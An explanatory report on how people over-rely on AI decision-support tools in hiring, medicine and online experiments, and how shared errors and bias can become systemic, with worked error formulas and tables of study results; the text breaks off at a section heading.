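# Systemic risk from AI decision support: over-reliance, bias amplification and shared errors

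## What does it mean for an AI system to shape decisions, and when is the risk systemic?

A decision-support system is software that gives a person a recommendation, score or ranking and leaves the final decision to them. Employers use these systems to rank job applicants, hospitals to flag patients and insurers to score claims. Since the 1980s, psychologists and engineers have studied how people use automated aids, at first mostly in aviation and industrial control rooms, and AI has made their questions relevant to offices and clinics. Bad decisions may become a systemic risk if many people accept the same kind of wrong advice, because their separate choices could add up to one pattern across an organisation, a market or a society.

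### What a recruiter sees

Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, describe how recruiters use AI recommendations at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. When a recruiter picks a vacancy from a queue, the screen first shows a list of recommended candidates, ranked by how closely the text of their CVs matches the text of the job advert. The recruiter can work through this list or skip it, and then searches a database of more than 180,000 CVs with keywords and filters. Jobindex hides names, photos, birth dates and gender. The recruiter decides whom to contact.

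By the time a recruiter chooses whom to contact, the software has already done much of the selection. On average, a recruiter views about 106 CVs per vacancy, fewer than one in 1,700 of those available, and contacts about 23 people. Most of the other candidates would be unsuitable for the job anyway, but some would be suitable, and the recruiter never sees their CVs.

The decision environment is what a person sees when deciding: which options appear, in what order, and with what summary, score and default. A filter removes some candidates from the screen. A ranking keeps them on the list, but if a recruiter reads from the top and stops after thirty names, the ranking has in effect determined which thirty are considered. The order also carries information, or seems to. In the hiring experiment in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (2020), 1,079 online participants chose their top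 four from ranked lists of ten candidates. The researchers told them that an algorithm had analysed full résumés, which the participants could not see. Deferring to the ranking is not in itself a mistake for someone who believes this, since the order may reflect facts missing from the screen.

Designers shape decisions by choosing the ranking rule. *Humble AI in the real-world* (2025) describes a prototype hiring tool with a switch that makes the ranking take account of uncertainty in the scores. Turning it on brings up a different set of candidates for the same vacancy, plus a second table of people whose scores are especially uncertain. The switch's starting position is the default, so it determines which candidates recruiters see unless they change it.

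Summaries and criteria can steer the choice even earlier. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 US recruiters who use generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text). The recruiters maintained that they had the final say, but the software had often defined the job's qualifications, drafted the interview rubric and summarised what the candidate said. The researchers therefore call it an "invisible architect". A recruiter can disagree with a summary, but has to go back to the interview to notice what it left out. The process becomes an automated workflow if the rubric then feeds a scoring tool and the scores feed a shortlist, with little or no human review between the steps.

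The interviews show that this happens, but not how often. The researchers got 19 of their interviews by approaching 560 people on LinkedIn, and recollections cannot establish whether anyone made a worse hire. An algorithm's influence can also help. Kaya and Bogers compared the gender balance of candidate lists across 58,765 vacancies. Recruiters working alone produced fairer lists than the algorithm alone, but the fairest lists came from recruiters who went through the recommendations first and then searched for themselves. However, recruiters chose whether to open the recommendations for each vacancy, partly by how hard the job looked, so the vacancies where they did may differ in other ways from those where they did not. Jobindex also does not know who eventually got the jobs.

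### Terms from human-factors research

Most of the vocabulary is older than modern AI. In "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper about industrial operators, the cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job leaves the operator with the parts the designer could not automate, plus the tiring work of monitoring the rest. The operator no longer practises the skills involved but must still step in when something rare and serious goes wrong, and so needs more training than before. Losing an ability through lack of practice after a system takes over the task is called deskilling. Bainbridge's paper explains why deskilling weakens human oversight, in which a person monitors a system and can correct or stop it.

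Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated recommendation over other information, including correct information that contradicts it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested for it in a 1999 study with simulated flight tasks and distinguished two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as when a recruiter rejects a strong applicant because of a low score, although the CV shows the right experience. An omission error is missing a problem, such as a false qualification, because the system did not flag it. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in 2010 and connected automation bias with complacency, the failure to keep watch on a machine that usually works. They found that both affect experts as well as beginners.

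An override is a decision that departs from the system's recommendation. It can be a good or a bad decision, so counting how often people override or follow the system reveals little about how good their decisions are.

### Why the acceptance rate misleads

Over-reliance means accepting wrong recommendations that the person could have rejected. Counting how often people go along with the system is a nearly useless way to detect it.

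Take a task with two options, interview or reject, and one correct answer. The system errs at rate e. People accept its wrong advice at rate w and its right advice at rate r. With only two options, anyone who rejects wrong advice lands on the correct answer, and anyone who rejects right advice lands on the incorrect one. Final mistakes therefore consist of wrong advice that people accepted and right advice that they turned down:

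final error = e·w + (1 − e)(1 − r)

Total acceptance is e·w + (1 − e)·r. As an example, two teams each make 1,000 decisions using a system that is wrong 10% of the time (e = 0.10).

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of accepting wrong advice (w) | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Rate of accepting right advice (r) | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Wrong advice accepted, out of 100 | 80 | 30 |
| Right advice rejected, out of 900 | 63 | 9 |
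| Total acceptance | 91.7% | 92.1% |
| Final error | 14.3% | 3.9% |

A manager who saw only the acceptance rates would think the two teams performed equally well, but Team A makes nearly four times as many mistakes as Team B. Team A makes more mistakes than the system would alone, because it catches 20 of the system's errors and adds 63 of its own. Team B catches 70 and adds 9.

If A is total acceptance, substituting it into the first formula gives a final error of 1 − e − A + 2ew. When e is 0.10 and A is 91.7%, the final error can be anywhere from 1.7% to 18.3% depending on w alone, which is why w needs to be measured.

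The measure w is an imperfect measure of over-reliance because it includes wrong advice that nobody could have spotted from the information available. A fair test has to give people the means to notice errors. In tasks with more than two options, a person can also reject wrong advice and still choose badly. In practice, the larger obstacle is that calculating w requires knowing which recommendations were wrong. Experimenters know because they plant the errors, but employers seldom do, because a rejected applicant never gets the chance to do the job well.

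### From habit to pattern

Team A has a quality problem, which need not be systemic. Mistakes that fall at random across applicants and employers harm the people they affect, but a good candidate wrongly rejected by one employer will probably have better luck with the next. The risk becomes systemic when the errors are correlated, which can happen in three ways.

One is repetition of the same error at scale. Bias is a systematic error in one direction, including one that disadvantages a social group, and an average error rate can hide it. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 applicants have a career gap, that all 100 deserve an interview, and that the system recommends rejecting all of them while getting the other 900 right. Team B's overall error rate is still 3.9%, but 30% of the applicants with a gap lose an interview they deserved, compared with a 1% error rate for everyone else. With Team A, 80%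 of the applicants with a gap lose one. A prejudiced human screener harms only the applicants they review, whereas biased software harms applicants wherever people follow its recommendations. However, one correction to the software also reaches all of its users at once.

Errors can also become correlated over time through a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs change the data or behaviour from which its later outputs are produced. Jobindex trained its recommender on the replies of candidates whom recruiters had contacted. A candidate whom nobody contacts sends no reply and so adds no training data, which means a type of candidate with low scores could stay under-represented. Kaya and Bogers do not report that this has skewed the rankings, and the recruiters' own searches should counteract it by bringing in people whom the algorithm left out. Where nothing counteracts it, a feedback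 loop can produce bias amplification, in which a bias grows larger than it was in the original data or judgments.

The remaining route runs between organisations, through algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, models this with two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm. A human evaluator's ranking is independent of the other firm's, but if both firms use the algorithm, they get the same ranking.

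If two firms each wrongly reject a good applicant 20% of the time, and their errors are independent, both reject the applicant 4% of the time. If they share one system with the same 20% error rate and always follow it, both reject the applicant 20% of the time. Neither firm has become less accurate, so neither would notice a problem in its own records. When every decision-maker a person applies to rejects them, the result is called systemic rejection (some authors say systemic exclusion). Researchers have looked for it in hiring data from many employers.

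Individual recruiters' over-reliance lets a shared error through. If we ignore recruiters' own mistakes, both firms wrongly reject a candidate only when recruiters at each firm accept the system's wrong advice. If they do so independently at Team A's rate of 0.80, the double rejection happens 0.20 × 0.80 × 0.80 of the time, or 12.8%. At Team B's rate of 0.30, it happens 1.8% of the time.

"Systemic risk" has a different meaning in European law. The EU AI Act uses the term for the large-scale harms that could spread from the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. A tool that recommends candidates on one job portal would not qualify, however closely its users followed it. The Act classes hiring software as high-risk instead and requires human oversight of it. For decision support, the risk is systemic when the same errors recur across many decisions,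 and a simple scoring formula can be enough to cause that.

### How widely people use AI at work

Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 16% of US employees used AI at work daily in August 2026. Some 32% used it a few times a week or more, and 53% at least a few times a year. Daily use was 44% in technology and 29% in finance. In November, Kemp's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) reported for Gallup that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, while most notice no change in mental effort. According to *Quanto do seu dia já passa por IA?* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, the same polling found that 21% of frequent users spend more time reviewing and correcting work.

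In December, *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported from Census Bureau survey data that 25.0% of US business establishments use AI and 28.2% expect to within six months. The share is above 60% in computing and publishing. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the overall share at 17% to 20% from December 2025 to early May. AI use is more common at larger firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 18% of firms used AI around the turn of the year, or 32% when firms were weighted by employment. These figures cannot be compared with those from earlier years because the Census Bureau widened its question in November 2025 from AI in "producing goods or services" to AI in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026).

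None of these surveys isolates decision support. They count a recruiter who drafts an email with a chatbot the same way as one who works from an AI-ranked shortlist. How often people use AI is also a poor guide to how much of their work involves it. Exame cites a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimate that generative AI played a part in only 5.3% of US working hours in August, down from 6.3% in the second quarter. But counting users leaves out the people affected by their decisions. The Jobindex recruiters in the Danish study contacted about 1.35 million candidates in 27 months.

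### The International AI Safety Report's assessment

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) is a research synthesis guided by more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. It describes automation bias as an established effect whose size varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result, and it cites further evidence of the effect in work with generative AI since the previous edition. In one randomised experiment it cites, 2,784 participants worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably.

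Bengio and colleagues are much more guarded about society-wide effects. Some researchers argue that weaker decision-making skills could leave people unable to oversee AI in critical sectors, and that small losses of individual autonomy could accumulate across economic, political and social systems until they cross a threshold. Bengio and colleagues call these possibilities "highly speculative" and say that methods to detect or measure such aggregate effects are lacking. The absence of findings is therefore weak evidence either way.

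That verdict, however, concerns a very broad claim. A claim about a single ranking used by several employers is narrower and easier to test, because the employers' records can show which applicants all of them rejected. The 2026 edition also omits bias, which the 2025 edition covered, so its caution about society-wide effects does not address whether decision-support systems spread or amplify bias.

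## How often do people follow a wrong recommendation?

Published figures for how often people follow wrong AI advice range from about 7% to about 80%. The figures at the two ends of that range measure different things. The experiments also differ in how often the system failed and whether people formed their own judgment before seeing its answer. In all of them, the researchers knew which recommendations were wrong, in most cases because they had planted the errors.

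### Reasoning puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

The 80% figure comes from *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), which reports three experiments with 1,372 participants. The experiments used seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could open a chat window beside each puzzle and consult GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give, at random, either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation, so about half of its answers were wrong. Participants typed in their own answers and were free to ignore the chatbot.

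In the first experiment, 359 people took the test in a university laboratory, a third of them without a chatbot. The others opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when they did, they adopted its answer 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% when it was wrong, almost exactly Team A's rates in the earlier worked example. People without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with one solved 71.0% of the puzzles on which it was right and 31.5% of those on which it was wrong. People with a chatbot were also more confident, at 77 out of 100 compared with 65, and those who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not reliably less confident than the rest.

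The 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence. It covers only puzzles on which people chose to open the chat, so they adopted the chatbot's wrong answer on about 42% of all the puzzles where one was available. It also includes people who would have given that answer anyway, because the chatbot's wrong answer was the one that the puzzle tempts everyone towards. The fall in accuracy is a better measure. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all the puzzles concerned, or by about 27 points on those where people opened the chat, if an unopened chat window had no effect. So on balance, roughly a quarter of the consultations that produced wrong advice led people to miss a puzzle they would otherwise have solved.

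In the second experiment, about half of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the chatbot, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. The limit did not make people more likely to follow wrong advice, which they did 72.3% of the time with the limit and 74.6% without it. Hurried people who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71.3% of the puzzles when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong, compared with the 32.6% that hurried people solved unaided.

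In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some of the 450 participants 20 cents for each right answer, with an entry in a $20 lottery, and told them after every puzzle whether they had got it right. This changed behaviour far more than the time limit did. These participants rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and accepted right advice slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they were better at telling the two apart. They still followed wrong advice in most cases. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, and few jobs provide feedback that is instant and always correct.

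### Film questions that the model cannot answer

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) measured whether people would rather admit that they did not know, which Shaw and Nave did not. In five experiments with 3,132 online participants, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let people decline to answer. They chose details mostly missing from text on the internet, because a language model trained on that text is likely to make something up. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got the questions wrong almost every time.

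Without AI, people declined to answer between 17% and 44% of the questions, depending on the experiment and on whether money was at stake. With AI, they declined between 1% and 8%. It made little difference whether they had to request the advice or it appeared automatically, as in the last experiment. When no money was at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly and people with AI answered 9.2% correctly. In the one experiment that measured confidence, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

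The fall in accuracy is more worrying than the disappearance of "I don't know". The number of right answers fell by two-thirds, which would not have happened if people had only replaced "I don't know" with wrong guesses. Many people must have given up right answers that they knew or would have guessed.

Money helped a little. In three of the experiments, half of the participants earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so they could expect to gain from answering only if they were more than 50% sure. In the last experiment, participants with both AI advice and money at stake got 14% of the questions right and declined 7%, which works out to an average loss of about 39 cents over the six questions. Those with money at stake but no AI lost about 4 cents. The effect of money on people's willingness to decline was small whether or not they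 had AI, contrary to Marcoccia and colleagues' prediction that AI advice would weaken it.

Delegating to the model could be sensible even though its advice was usually wrong, contrary to what Marcoccia and colleagues argue. Participants did not know that the researchers had chosen the questions to make the model fail, and someone who has found chatbots reliable about films has a decent reason to trust one about the colour of a uniform. Most participants also knew too little to reject the advice, so accepting it was not over-reliance in the strict sense. The exception is the people who would have answered correctly on their own but no longer did so after seeing the advice.

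### Radiologists, physicians and pathologists

Professionals have the knowledge to catch errors, so their results matter more for workplaces. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, identifies a 2023 mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Beside each image they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product, although no such product existed. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the tool seem credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

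Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong. These figures do not show how the radiologists would have done without a suggestion.

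*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in mid-2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70% of participants in each group consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

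Physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment the gap was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The score averages all six cases, but the researchers put errors in only three. If those errors did not lower scores on the other three cases, the loss on the flawed ones was about 28 points. Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained group, so it shows that training did not prevent the problem but not whether training reduced it.

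All of these are commission errors. Omission errors are harder to plant, because the system has to give no alert. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The sample is tiny and the researchers deliberately filled the test set with AI errors, but the size of the drop suggests that people can take a missing alert as a sign that nothing is wrong.

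The 7% figure comes from Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*. Their 28 participants, nearly all of them qualified pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later they repeated the task with predictions from a working AI model, which was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the level that direct DNA sequencing requires. In 38 of the 560 AI-aided estimates, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong estimate after seeing a wrong prediction. In another 29, a correct prediction led an expert to correct a mistake.

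That is 7% of all the estimates, including the many where the AI was right and there was no wrong advice to follow. It is therefore not comparable with Shaw and Nave's 79.8%, which counts only wrong advice that people had seen. If, for illustration, the AI had been on the wrong side of the threshold in a quarter of the 560 estimates, the 38 cases would make up 27% of its errors, and a larger share of the errors where the expert had been right at first. The 7% could also overstate the AI's influence, because experts who estimate the same image twice will sometimes land on different sides of 25% by chance, and without a second unaided reading there is no way to subtract those cases.

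In the same data, whether AI helped depends on the measure. By the 25% threshold, its advice overturned more right answers than wrong ones. But without time pressure, the experts' estimates were on average 11.7 points from the truth with AI and 13.6 points without it. Rosbach and colleagues also modelled the final estimate as a weighted mix of the expert's first estimate and the AI's prediction. The weights were 0.55 and 0.44, so the experts gave the advice nearly as much weight as their own reading. With a ten-second countdown, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48. The advice overturned 19 right answers both with and without the countdown, but those answers ended up further from the truth with it.

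Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, also asked for a judgement first. In the study, 94 radiographers and student radiographers each looked for fractures and other problems in three X-ray examinations, then saw an AI tool's verdict and could change their answers. The tool had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations used here. Participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the tool was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. They reported less trust in AI at the end than at the beginning, so they seem to have noticed its errors.

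### Why the results differ so much

| Experiment | Participants | How often the advice was wrong | Own judgement first? | Result when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | 359 people in a laboratory | About half the time | No | 79.8% adopted it after opening the chat; accuracy 31.5%, compared with 45.8% unaided |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, no money at stake | Online participants | Almost always | No | 9.2% of questions right, compared with 27.5% without AI |
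| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 12 of the last 40 images | No | 19.8% to 45.5% right, compared with 79.7% to 82.3% with right advice |
| Qazi and colleagues | 44 physicians | 3 of 6 cases | Not required | Average score 73.3%, compared with 84.9% with error-free advice |
| Rainey and colleagues | 94 radiographers and students | 9 of 21 examinations | Yes | Accuracy fell by 4.8 points |
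| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 pathology experts | A real model's own errors | Yes, two weeks before | 38 right answers overturned in 560 estimates |

Harm was mildest in the two experiments where participants made their own judgement before seeing the AI's advice. That fits the idea that people who have already committed to an answer weigh the advice against it. But these two experiments also used real AI models, whose mistakes are sometimes obvious, whereas researchers write errors to be believable. None of the studies in this group varied only the order, so the table cannot show how much of the difference is due to it.

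Experiments that measure responses to wrong advice need plenty of it, so test systems fail far more often than anyone would tolerate in a product. Sánchez makes this objection to the mammography study, where 30% of the suggestions in the main test were wrong. A high failure rate inflates the total damage, but it could make people less likely to accept each wrong answer, because a system that keeps failing gives them reasons to doubt it. People at work could therefore accept a larger share of wrong answers than people did in some of these experiments, even though the errors are rarer.

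Marcoccia and colleagues' film questions are the extreme case, because the assistant people used was almost always wrong on them. When the researchers tried the six questions on three stronger models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. The 9.2% is therefore not an estimate of how wrong people become when they use an AI assistant in general.

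The difficulty of the case also matters. In *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification*, a 2020 study of liver cancer, pathologists working alone were right on 92% of the easier cases and 76% of the hardest ones. When they used the model and it was wrong, they were right on 65% of the easier cases and 31% of the hardest. Some of that drop would have happened without the model, since images that mislead a model probably confuse people too. Even so, the researchers concluded that pathologists might have relied on the model more when they were less confident.

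As expected, more expert people relied less on AI wherever researchers measured expertise. Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced experts gave the AI less weight, and a French study, *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, identified young pathologists as the most vulnerable to over-reliance. Experts still follow some wrong recommendations, as the mammography figures show, and their expertise may also lead them to turn down good advice.

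In both sets of experiments with the general public, people accepted wrong advice less often when money was at stake, but the sums were only ten or twenty cents. In the medical experiments, no patient depended on the answer. Radiologists in practice have a much stronger reason to look twice, because they could miss a real cancer, but they also have more images waiting.

People also follow wrong advice from human experts. In an experiment that Sánchez describes, physicians received the same wrong advice labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

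### How good does the advice have to be?

So far this account has concentrated on wrong advice, but people with access to a system get right advice as well. Whether access helps them overall depends on the mix. Let U be people's accuracy when they work unaided, R their accuracy when the system is right, and W their accuracy when it is wrong. If the system is right in a share p of cases, people with access are right in pR + (1 − p)W of them. That exceeds U when

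p > (U − W) / (R − W)

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, U was 45.8%, R was 71.0% and W was 31.5%, so the break-even point is 36%. A chatbot that was right on more than 36% of the puzzles would have raised people's scores. The chatbot in the experiment was right about half of the time, and people with access to it did better on average than people without it (about 51% compared with 46%). For Rainey and colleagues' radiographers, the same calculation gives a break-even point of 26%. These numbers assume that people would treat the system the same way however often it was right, which is a significant simplification.

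The break-even point, the accuracy a system needs before its advice helps more than it harms, rises as people get better at the task. In the third experiment, participants with money and feedback solved 64.2% of the puzzles unaided. With the chatbot they solved 81.0% when it was right and 45.5% when it was wrong, which puts their break-even point at 53%, compared with 31% for the control group. Motivated participants resisted wrong advice more often, but they also had more right answers to lose. For the liver-cancer pathologists, the break-even point was about 71% on the hardest cases and 80% on the easier ones. A tool that would help a novice can therefore make an expert worse.

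When the system is good enough, the gains can be large. Sánchez reviews a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with AI support or to standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 compared with 1.76), so the extra detections did not come with more missed tumours. In a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, software that marks suspicious growths in real time raised the share of patients in whom doctors detected a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. In both settings the software marks a spot and the doctor can check it by looking, which is much easier than checking a written diagnosis.

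The evidence on written diagnoses is mixed. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomised 50 US physicians to work through cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The problem here seems to be that physicians did not use correct advice. Qazi's group found a much larger benefit in an earlier trial in Pakistan, where physicians scored 71% with GPT-4o and 43% with conventional resources, according to LUMS, his university in Lahore. The physicians in that trial had all been trained to use language models, according to *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*. Training is one possible reason for the difference. Another is that the Pakistani physicians scored much lower without the model, which left more room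 for improvement.

A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI help outperformed people without it by 0.64 standard deviations, but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest this is because people who are better than a system at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision.

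The experiments in the meta-analysis appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, so few of them involve chatbots like today's. Stronger models should have increased the number of tasks that AI does better alone, and on those tasks the serious mistake is increasingly overriding a correct recommendation. The relevant comparison is still between people with AI help and people working alone wherever the law or common sense requires a person to decide.

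### What laboratory rates leave out

The number of wrong decisions depends on both how often the system errs and how often people accept its errors. If people accept 80% of wrong recommendations, they would follow a wrong recommendation in 1.6% of decisions when the system errs in 2% of cases, and in 24% when it errs in 30%. In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the system's error rate.

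The experiments also last only one or two sittings, with between three and 60 cases or questions per person. Someone who uses the same tool every day for a year has time to learn where it fails, but also to stop checking its answers. Experimenters decide which questions people face, whereas people at work choose when to use the system and may avoid it for cases where they distrust it. They can also ask a colleague or look the answer up. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether participants who rejected the AI's answer had consulted another source, so it is unclear how people caught its errors even in a simple online task.

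For systemic risk, another difficulty is that an average acceptance rate hides large differences between cases. The earlier calculation of how often two firms would both wrongly reject the same applicant assumed that every error is equally easy to catch. The liver-cancer figures suggest otherwise. When the prediction was wrong, pathologists were wrong on 35% of the easier cases and 69% of the hardest. In an equal mix of the two, they would be wrong 52% of the time. If every case were equally hard, two pathologists reading independently would both be wrong on 27% of cases. Because both are more likely to be wrong on the hard cases, the true figure is 30%. The gap is small here, but the average always understates shared errors when difficulty varies, and the gap grows with the number of reviewers. With five pathologists, all of them would be wrong on about 8% of cases instead of 4%.

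## Why do people stop checking?

People who could catch a system's errors may stop looking because their attention runs short, verifying an answer takes work, the system seems more reliable than they are, or a long run of correct output makes the next check feel pointless. People also accept errors they looked for but could not recognise, and more vigilance would not help them.

The experiment with 2,784 participants that the International AI Safety Report cites bears on all of these causes. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked online workers to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. Participants saw ten tables, one at a time, each with a claim supposedly from an AI, and marked the claim as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the claims themselves, imitating errors that language models had made on similar tables.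 The results come from the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong claim.

Beck and colleagues assigned participants to conditions at random. Half had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a claim. Half saw three correct claims at the start, and the others saw three wrong ones. Half could win a £0.75 bonus, on top of a £1.95 fee, if they finished among the most accurate 10%.

### The effort of checking and correcting

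The extra work of typing in the right value made participants reject fewer claims. They let more errors through but also left more correct claims alone, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. In the raw data they were slightly more accurate than participants who didn't have to do this (68% compared with 66%), but the difference disappeared once Beck and colleagues adjusted for participants' characteristics. Similar overall accuracy would not be reassuring in cancer screening, where a missed error can do far more harm than a needless correction.

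The typing added to the work of correcting, and everyone still had to read the table to form a view. Checking has a cost of its own, and *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) sets out how that cost can lead a sensible person to defer to a system that is less accurate than they are. Suppose a right decision earns γ, a wrong one costs β, and working out the answer takes effort worth λ. If P_H is the person's chance of being right and P_AI is the system's, the person does best to accept the system's answer when

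P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

A person who would be right 90% of the time can still do better by accepting the answer of a system that is right 85% of the time. If the effort is worth 6% of γ + β, the right-hand side is 0.90 − 0.06 = 0.84, which is below the system's 0.85.

### Limited attention

Participants in the annotation experiment spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each later one. Their attention may have faded, but they may also have got faster with practice. Everyone also saw the same first three tables, which may have taken longer to read than the later ones.

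The errors participants missed suggest that inattention was a minor cause. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that they needed to understand the reporting rules to spot. People who had stopped looking would have missed the easy errors too. Participants also spent about as long on wrong claims as on correct ones (54 and 55 seconds), so many seem to have read the table without seeing the problem.

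Hurrying people does not reliably make them more credulous. In Shaw and Nave's study, a time limit on puzzles barely changed how often people followed wrong advice. But these tasks last minutes, and short experiments cannot reproduce the situation Bainbridge warned about, in which operators monitor a process for whole shifts.

### Belief that the system knows better

Beck and colleagues found that attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographics did. Participants who viewed AI and automation less favourably let fewer errors through and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct claims. However, only 1,230 of the 2,784 participants had filled in the attitude survey, a week before the task, and sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways, such as how carefully they work. Scepticism also helped in this task because more than half of the claims that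 counted were wrong. If the system had been right 95% of the time, sceptics could easily have lost more accuracy by rejecting correct claims than they gained by catching errors.

According to *Human Learning about AI* (2024), people judge an AI system much as they would judge a person, so they expect one that succeeds at a hard task to succeed at easier ones. AI systems often fail at those easier tasks, but someone who has watched one solve a difficult problem may not think to check its arithmetic.

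Some people rely on AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 1,501 online participants to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. They showed participants GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, adjusted to match how often such statements were true. Participants would have done better by adopting the AI's verdict whenever its estimate was below about 33% or above about 69%. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this under-reliance almost entirely to participants overrating their own information, and found little sign that participants undervalued the AI's.

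The same participants overrode the AI too often, yet they still worked less when it was confident. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when it gave even odds. Some of that drop may be because the statements the AI was confident about were also slightly easier for people. In a follow-up experiment, people who saw the AI's estimates made roughly a tenth less effort than people who did not, but they were more accurate (72.3% compared with 68.9%).

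### Long runs of correct output

Beck and colleagues expected the first three claims to shape how much participants trusted the rest, but found no effect. Three claims may be too few. A system that errs 10% of the time gets three in a row right 73% of the time, so three correct answers are weak evidence of its quality. Three wrong answers in a row are strong evidence, but the task gave no feedback, so participants could learn from them only if they spotted the errors themselves.

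A longer run of correct answers is stronger evidence that a system is reliable. A system with a 5% error rate gets 20 answers in a row right about 36% of the time, but 60 in a row only about 5% of the time. After 60 correct answers, a user can reasonably conclude that the error rate is probably below 5%, and check less. But someone who stops checking will not notice if an update to the system or a change in the cases makes errors more common.

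### When a check is worth making

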